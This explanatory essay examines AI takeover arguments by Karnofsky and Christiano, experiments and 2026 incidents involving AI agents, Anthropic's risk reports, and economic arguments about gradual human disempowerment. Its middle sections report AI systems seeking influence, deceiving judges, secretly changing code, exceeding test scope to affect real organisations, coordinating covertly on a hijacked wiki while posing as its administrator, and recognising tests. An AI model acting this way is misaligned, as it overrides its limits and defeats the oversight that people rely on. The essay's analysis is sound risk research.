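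Adding AI workers can't speed up experiments that take a fixed amount of time, such as a trial that follows patients for five years. Training runs can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Mathematics and programming have few such delays, because a computer can check the answer immediately. Progress is therefore likely to be much faster in software than in medicine and construction.

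### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

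Scores on Anthropic's own capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't properly check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

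AI has increased activity inside AI companies more than it has increased progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

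Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is a Claude model) guesses that making research labour five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, ten times what its staff reported. In the production function with a = 0.5, Redwood's guess fits r = −0.2 well. Anthropic's estimate fits r of about −1, at which progress can at most double, however fast labour becomes. If METR is right that progress has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's threshold was probably too high.

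We can't tell from today's measurements whether progress will soon level off or explode as AI labour grows. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have about four times its human labour. With that much labour, every value of r in the table above predicts progress between 1.8 and 2.3 times as fast. The predictions differ clearly only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

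Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback loop. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each one-point rise on a general index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and there are signs that it is rising.

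### Which catastrophes need explosive growth

Some of the dangers depend heavily on speed. A country could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive military advantage only if it advanced much faster than its rivals could copy its progress. Chan and colleagues also worry that an intelligence explosion would bring new weapons and cyberattacks before society had time to prepare. Tight limits on research progress would reduce both dangers, and slow robot production would delay any plan that needs a large robot army.

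Replacing people requires much less. If a company swaps its accountants for AI workers, the accountants lose their jobs even if the company produces no more than before. A ruler who replaces officials, censors and analysts only needs AIs that won't refuse to do the same work. For these purposes, AI workers only have to be good enough, cheap enough and about as numerous as the people they replace.

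A ceiling on output may even make things worse for workers. With r = −0.2 and a thousand times as much labour, labour's share of income in the production function falls from a half to a fifth. That fifth is split among a thousand times as many workers, and the owners of capital get the rest.

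## Whether human-level AIs could overpower humanity by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that a very large AI workforce could turn on the people it works for and defeat all of humanity combined, even if each AI were no more capable than a skilled person. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has five premises:

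1. AIs can do roughly whatever a skilled person can do at a computer.
2. People can copy them, so they soon form a population comparable in size to humanity.
3. They come to hold money, computers and equipment, and they win human allies.
4. They share aims opposed to ours and act together.
5. A population with those abilities, resources and aims could defeat us.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and then works out what would happen. Because he assumes the AIs are hostile, he can show at most that an attack could succeed. He thinks this is worrying enough, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation even if they tried. His main intuition comes from comparing the AIs to a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using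 only the internet, and most of us would be worried about them.

Karnofsky's starting figure of several hundred million copies is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, but far smaller than the human population. To catch up, the AIs would have to earn money and rent more computers. He expects them to manage this, since each could do the work of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader.

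In his story, people do most of the work of making AIs powerful, because it is profitable. Companies put them into management, vehicles, robots and eventually weapons. The AIs behave well nearly all the time, much as people on the verge of revolution mostly avoid isolated attacks on their government that would fail. At some point the AIs gain control of computers and property that people can't easily shut down. They then build strength until they can win an open conflict.

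### Christiano's version

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a two-part catastrophe that needs no conspiracy. In the first part, people use AI to pursue measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, and gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want.

The second part is closer to Karnofsky's story. Training tries an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence for itself would also score well, because doing well in training is a way to be given more to do. Giving more power to systems that seem trustworthy may not help, because seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence.

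Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. It might happen often, because many goals lead to seeking influence and few match what the developers intended. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

In what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", influence-seeking systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts some automated systems, their failures disrupt others, and eventually the systems have more to gain from the breakdown than from obeying. They don't need to conspire. In a bank run, similarly, each depositor has a reason to withdraw once others do. This is easier to believe than Karnofsky's premise about shared aims, because the systems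 need only similar incentives. But it requires people to have handed over so much that they can't cope when the machines fail. Christiano also imagines a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

### Skill and numbers

Philosophers usually question such arguments' assumption that AIs would be hostile, but there are also doubts about whether AIs are competent enough. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects us from a sudden takeover for now. A secret plan is especially vulnerable to mistakes because one visible failure can end it. If a plan has a hundred steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works about 37% of the time.

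METR looked for something like this in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the study found that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. But the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and couldn't do meaningful damage. Models have improved a lot since March, and Skorburg doesn't expect the gap between capability and reliability to last.

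Running costs might also keep the number of copies low. Frontier agents running on all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 would work as many hours as 3–14% of the world's working-age population. That is close to Karnofsky's starting point, but many companies own the chips and need them for other things.

Karnofsky replies that a small population could be even more dangerous. If people deliberately ran only a few human-level AIs, a single AI that got loose could multiply across a great deal of spare computing power with little competition. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This scenario seems less likely while compute is scarce. At today's prices, agents doing the work of a million full-time employees would cost at least $18 billion a year, so an escaped AI would have to find a lot of money or steal a lot of computer time without anyone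 noticing. Karnofsky's argument becomes stronger if human-level AI becomes cheap to run.

### Bodies, off switches and weapons

Karnofsky argues that AIs could act outside computers, even without bodies, by recruiting people and by operating robots and military equipment remotely. There is already some evidence that AIs can act through people. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate real people, as Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*.

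But the AIs would also have to keep themselves running after they won. Power stations need staff and humanoid robots are still scarce, so AIs that killed everyone today would soon lose their electricity. Chips also wear out, and although the AIs might get by for a long time on existing chips and salvaged parts, they would still need many thousands of robots to maintain even a small industrial base. This shortage of robots makes extinction much less plausible for the next few years. It does less to rule out the other outcomes that Karnofsky counts as defeat, because the AIs could enslave people to keep the power stations running.

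Another objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, especially if their intentions became obvious while most of them were still running in a few places. But he doubts it would be enough, because a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself before showing any hostility. Christiano adds that the option becomes less useful as people delegate more. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world with 100 billion AI "employees" and said that people could no longer undo the arrangement, partly because they would have no other way to get things done and partly because nearly all the workers would oppose it. Switching off the servers would therefore work best early on, before the AIs had given people much reason to do it.

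To win a war, the AIs might need new weapons, and critics doubt that extra researchers would produce them quickly. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any obvious acceleration in science. One reply is that ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without the additional researchers. If so, a vast AI research staff would also achieve less than its size suggests. New weapons must also be tested and manufactured, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production.

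Some people who expect an AI takeover reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would need far fewer experiments. This may be true of a superintelligence, but Karnofsky's argument is meant to apply to AIs of human ability. His stronger point is that AIs wouldn't have to invent weapons if armies had already put them in charge of the existing ones.

### Why would they act together?

Karnofsky argues that if AIs all side with each other, only the total strength of AIs and of humans matters, so it doesn't help that many companies and governments have AIs that might otherwise keep each other in check. This is correct, but it depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs would all side with each other.

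To conspire, AIs from rival companies would have to discover each other's aims and trust each other's promises while their owners were watching. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other, but their owners could read the emails, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Any method that lets AIs verify each other's intentions would probably help people verify them too. A conspiracy is still possible, though, because companies may not look very hard.

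Copies of the same model would find it much easier to coordinate, because they have had the same training and each can predict fairly well what the others will do. Copies of just a handful of models could make up most of the world's AI workers. The similarity also helps people, because what they learn by testing one copy largely applies to the rest.

Waiting would be risky for the conspiring AIs. Developers keep training new models, which may have different aims and may report the plot or compete with the conspirators. The conspirators would have to act while they were still weak or interfere with the new models, and either could expose the plot.

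Rebelling AIs would also have to organise themselves. A company that suddenly got a million new employees would need managers, job descriptions and a way to settle disagreements. The AIs would need most of these things too, and would have to set them up in secret.

### How teams of agents behave

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents, each with one project manager and eight programmers, on the same software tasks. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

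The agents could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases with no false alarms would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, or about 16 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to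 17 points. So a developer can't tell how a team will behave on one task from tests of a single agent or from results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves it to somebody else to act. The teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they noticed. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

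Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety specification for the team.

The agents were all cooperative and did harm by sticking too closely to their own assignments, whereas a revolt would require them to depart from those assignments. The study covers only Claude models, so other developers' agents may behave differently. Its results do count against relying on AI workers to report each other's misconduct, because that defence requires them to take responsibility for problems outside their own tasks, and agents in these teams were worse at doing so.

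In other cases, agents have organised themselves without instructions. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Moody, OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some posed as its administrator.

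People describe these events very differently. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien have long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, they write that the agents "debated, pressured one another, anointed leaders". Moody thinks even calling the agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but still finds parts of what happened worrying.

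Groups of agents found a way to communicate and worked together outside the limits their developer had set, so it's now hard to maintain that AIs can't organise themselves in numbers. But the agents on the wiki were trying to solve tasks, and Yudkowsky and colleagues mention cheating on tasks and acquiring resources and internet access. An agent that gathers resources to get a better score isn't trying to overthrow anyone, but the influence-seeking that Christiano describes could look much the same in its early stages.

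### Do today's models have hostile aims?

Karnofsky argues in a separate Cold Takes post that AIs could develop dangerous aims. Developers train AIs by trial and error, and the people who judge the results sometimes mistakenly punish an AI for telling them an unwelcome truth or reward one that has misled them into thinking all is well. Over time, this teaches AIs to deceive. This is a believable account of how deception could arise, but an AI that deceives its judges to get a good score may not aim to rule anyone.

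Models have misbehaved in ways that fit this account. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models into high-stakes simulations and found that some secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments show what models can do under some conditions, but little about how often they do it.

In tests, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model overstepped the limits of a narrow assignment while carrying it out, which is dangerous but not evidence of a wider aim.

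Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found none as serious. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misconduct. Claude also did the second stage of the review, which covered 9.2 million transcripts. Using Claude is a sensible way to find accidents, but it could not be relied on to report a conspiracy among its own copies.

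Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder problems. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

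METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

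Models may recognise when they are being tested, so such methods may not distinguish a model with good aims from one that behaves well only when it notices a test. Anthropic lists test recognition among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

METR's reassurance therefore depends on AIs still being too limited, and their capabilities are the part of the situation changing fastest. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from automated research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it thought that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

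### Would people see it coming?

Small failures might not alarm people enough to stop a large one. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Christiano worries that if developers are good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized failure that would persuade everyone to act may never happen.

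The incidents of 2026 prompted more action than a committed pessimist would have predicted. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing about them on September 30, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

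The warnings were slow to arrive, however. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the company's first substantial disclosure to the end of July. One of the four break-ins by Claude models happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. Delays of two to seven months may be tolerable while agents can't do much damage, but in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs would use those months to hide and grow.

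A company that slows down after an incident also has no agreed way to tell when it can safely speed up again. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that models may have learned to do well on the existing tests.

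## How people could lose income and political power when AI replaces their labour

People could lose control of their lives even if every AI does what its owner wants. Most adults live on their own wages or a relative's, and part of their political influence comes from employers and governments needing their work. If AI workers do that work for less, people could lose both the income and the influence.

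### How a cheap machine limits a wage

Suppose a lawyer charges $50 for the hour it takes to draft a court filing, and an AI worker can do it for $5. Clients won't pay a person much more than that for the same draft, so a lawyer can earn at most about $5 from an hour of drafting.

The lawyer may still end up better paid, as long as part of the job needs a person. Suppose each case takes an hour of drafting and an hour in court, and only people may appear in court. A case used to cost $100, so the lawyer earned $50 an hour. Now AI does the drafting for $5, and lawyers can handle twice as many cases. If enough clients will pay $80 a case to fill those hours, lawyers earn $75 an hour. If lawyers have to cut the price to $40 to find that many clients, they earn $35 an hour. Once a machine can also handle the hearing for $5, the whole case costs $10, and the lawyer can earn only $5 an hour and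 has no other task to switch to.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens when machines can do every job in an economy. Compute is still scarce, so an hour of human work is worth what the compute it saves could produce elsewhere. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. This limit on wages isn't very low currently, since a frontier agent's work can still cost as much as an ordinary salary.

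Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, and machines eventually do all such work. People in supplementary work, such as hotel staff and live performers, might keep their jobs, but only while they cost less than the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of national income then shrinks towards zero as compute grows. If the economy's compute can do ten times as much work as all its people, labour gets at most an eleventh of national income.

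How disruptive automation is for workers depends on what limits it. If the limit is compute, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and each software advance immediately automates another task, some workers' pay drops suddenly. The current shortage of compute suggests a more gradual transition while the shortage lasts.

### Why wages could collapse before machines can do everything

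Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that tasks are automated in that order, starting with the least. Automation raises productivity, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is larger early on, so wages rise until the second overtakes it. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They soon fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%.

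Investment works in the other direction, because when there are more machines, people become the scarce input again. Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
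| Aggressive | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation, then slow progress on the hardest tasks | Never | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a guess the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages collapse to about 36% of their initial level. In the baseline case, output then grows by 18% a year.

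Restrepo seems to reach the opposite conclusion, with a proof that total wages end up at least as high as they were before human-level AI. If they didn't, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. The catch is what "before" means. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute at all, and the workers in Korinek and Suh's model likewise end up earning what they would have earned with no machines. People today earn much more than that, because they have machines to work with that can't yet replace them. So the two models are compatible, and Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. (Better technology could raise the floor in both.)

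The guarantee also fails if people and machines compete for another scarce resource, such as land. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even in the business-as-usual case.

Much therefore depends on whether some necessary work still requires people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks at physical tasks, which are often easy for people and hard for machines. If compute eventually stops growing, people keep a role in the economy as long as those tasks are expensive enough to automate. If compute grows without limit, they keep that role only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, which is a demanding condition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be the human work of checking what AIs produce. That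 would keep some people in well-paid work, but only while the checking needs a person.

Society could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, though the lost output would grow over time. Either policy requires a government willing to pay for it.

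### What the labour market shows so far

The American economy as a whole shows no sign of collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, a tiny number for an economy of that size.

The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks because the number of people in work hardly changed. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, but the labour force shrank by 1 million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%.

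An economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) points to ageing and lower immigration to explain this, and they fit the figures better than AI does. AI could be behind it if people had given up looking for jobs that no longer exist, but the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, and only 328,000 had stopped looking because they thought there was no work for them.

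The best evidence that AI affects employment concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

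Older workers show no such gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and it grew by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

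This looks like an early stage of the lawyer example, in which AI does the junior's drafting and the senior lawyer still goes to court. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Higher interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, but as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they don't explain well why the fall is concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

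Pay hasn't diverged in the same way, and so far employers have adjusted how many people they hire instead. If AI were already capping wages in exposed jobs, base pay there should be falling behind pay in other jobs.

Delegating work to AI has become much more common than losing a job to it. A fifth of the workers in Epoch AI's survey had shifted work from colleagues or contractors to AI, but most of those colleagues evidently still have jobs. In the scenario, employers no longer need most people, whereas 59.3% of people aged 16 and over in the United States are in work. That share has barely changed since January, and the clearest sign of harm is slower hiring in one age group.

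### From lost wages to lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the loss of work could lead to an existential catastrophe with no coup and no conspiracy among AIs. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
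3. When AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so a drift away from human interests in one spreads to the rest.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

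People can have influence simply because others need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour is about 60%. Most people have money because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If that money goes to the owners of AI instead, firms will make what those owners want, or what other firms' AIs order.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers willing to do it, and the soldiers may have relatives in the crowd. Clerks can lose a file on purpose, and police officers can choose not to enforce a law. Kulveit and colleagues think that these everyday limits on power may matter more than elections, and that automation would remove them even if no government intended it.

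The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which has always limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AIs that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other could sustain an ideology even after it stopped benefiting people.

People could lose income and political power to AI without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to rivals that don't, and a country that forgoes AI in its army or civil service worries about neighbours that use it. Firms that profit from AI lobby for looser rules, and a state that depends on their taxes has good reason to agree. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession won't train for it, so the supply of skilled workers shrinks and employers have even more reason to automate. The recent fall in entry-level hiring could start such a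 cycle, since it is hard to become an experienced programmer without an entry-level job.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps much richer than today, but have less and less control over what happens. In the more severe one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Restrepo's guarantee also fails in this case. Whether the milder outcome is a catastrophe depends on how much one values control. Many people might accept a smaller say in exchange for a doubled income, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

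### What oil states show

Some governments already live on income that their citizens don't produce, and their history is a partial test of what AI could do. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer people and worse government than their wealth would suggest. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the power of whoever is in charge. A government funded by oil gains little by building schools. Human-level AI would put every government in that position, and the incentive would be stronger, because AI doesn't run out and can replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

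Their essay cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler was generous because the threat of revolt gave him a reason to buy support.

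Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in an autocracy with advanced AI, since surveillance would expose a revolt early and drones could put it down. That seems right if the ruler controls the machines, in which case the comparison offers most hope to existing democracies.

Resource wealth has on average held economies back, but Norway combined it with high growth and low inequality (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011). Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

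Some of Drago and Laine's other evidence is weaker. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals and widespread extreme poverty, but those minerals are still in the ground, and the country has been through long wars. They also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supply 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, and Drago and Laine would see a shift towards the pattern of resource-rich states as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But the share alone is a poor warning sign, because by their own figures Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo about a third from mining, and the two countries are very different.

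Political scientists also disagree about whether oil damages democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some careful ones find no effect or find harm only in certain places or periods, and a few find a benefit. One plausible explanation is that resource wealth does harm mainly where institutions are already weak. If so, established democracies have a good chance of handling AI wealth well, and the danger is greatest where governments already neglect people.

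No oil state has yet reached the point of needing almost none of its citizens, however. Norway still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. We therefore can't tell from the record of oil states whether good institutions would survive in a country that needed almost none of its people.

### Could redistribution replace wages?

Governments could share out what the machines earn. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns.

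Replacing lost wages should be affordable in the long run. If wages disappeared and output stayed the same, the American government would have to redistribute about 60% of GDP to replace them. If output had grown tenfold, 6% would be enough, and at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation that would take about 14 years. The early years would be harder, because three years of such growth would bring the bill down only to about 37% of GDP, and in the aggressive scenario wages have already collapsed by then. A fund built up in advance would help, but even Norway's would pay each citizen only about $9,000 a year if the government spent 3% of it annually.

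Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution mainly because it would make citizens depend on the government for their income, not because of its cost. A government that depends on taxpayers has to keep them productive and reasonably content. Once AI replaced their labour, redistribution would solve the economic problem, but it would give the government more power over citizens just as it had less reason to listen to them.

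Depending on the state doesn't by itself make people powerless where elections work. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners used to work, and they live among people whose work the state still needs, so they don't show what would happen if nearly everyone were in their position.

Drago and Laine add that a country paying a generous universal income might fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI. This is a serious worry while the payments take a third of GDP, but it would be much smaller if their share fell to 6%.

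Giving people shares in AI companies or in compute would make them less dependent on each year's budget, but it wouldn't guarantee them influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that England's landed aristocrats held most of the capital when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A small shareholder in an economy growing at 18% a year could similarly lose influence while getting richer. Owners also need the state's cooperation, because courts and police have to enforce their property rights.

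### Votes and obedient AIs

Citizens without jobs could still vote, and if they were a majority, they could elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less. In their account, politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and advise on them, few people would understand the results, and a government with automated police would have little to fear from protests. These changes would weaken voters, but a large majority that agrees on something simple, such as a monthly payment, doesn't need to understand every law to vote for it. To stop such a majority, someone would have to persuade people to vote against their own interests or else rig or ignore the election, and rigging or ignoring it would be a deliberate seizure of power rather than a gradual drift.

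Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose influence even if each AI does exactly what its user asks. An AI that cuts a company's staff is serving the company, which may have no choice if its competitors are doing the same. An AI that understood what people wanted could also warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, and their proposals include AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

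People in that position need a way to make binding agreements, such as a law that applies to every firm or a treaty between countries. AIs might well make these easier to negotiate and enforce. But those who profit from having no agreement would also use AIs, and could probably afford more compute.

### Is the loss permanent?

The loss of influence has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, and this part of the argument has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy that runs on AI can't easily go back to human workers who never learned the jobs. They also argue that abusive governments of the past depended on people to keep them going and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, whereas an automated government might survive such a failure. Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Kulveit and colleagues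 say future research should identify the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, nevertheless estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement about extinction, an outcome the economic models don't address.

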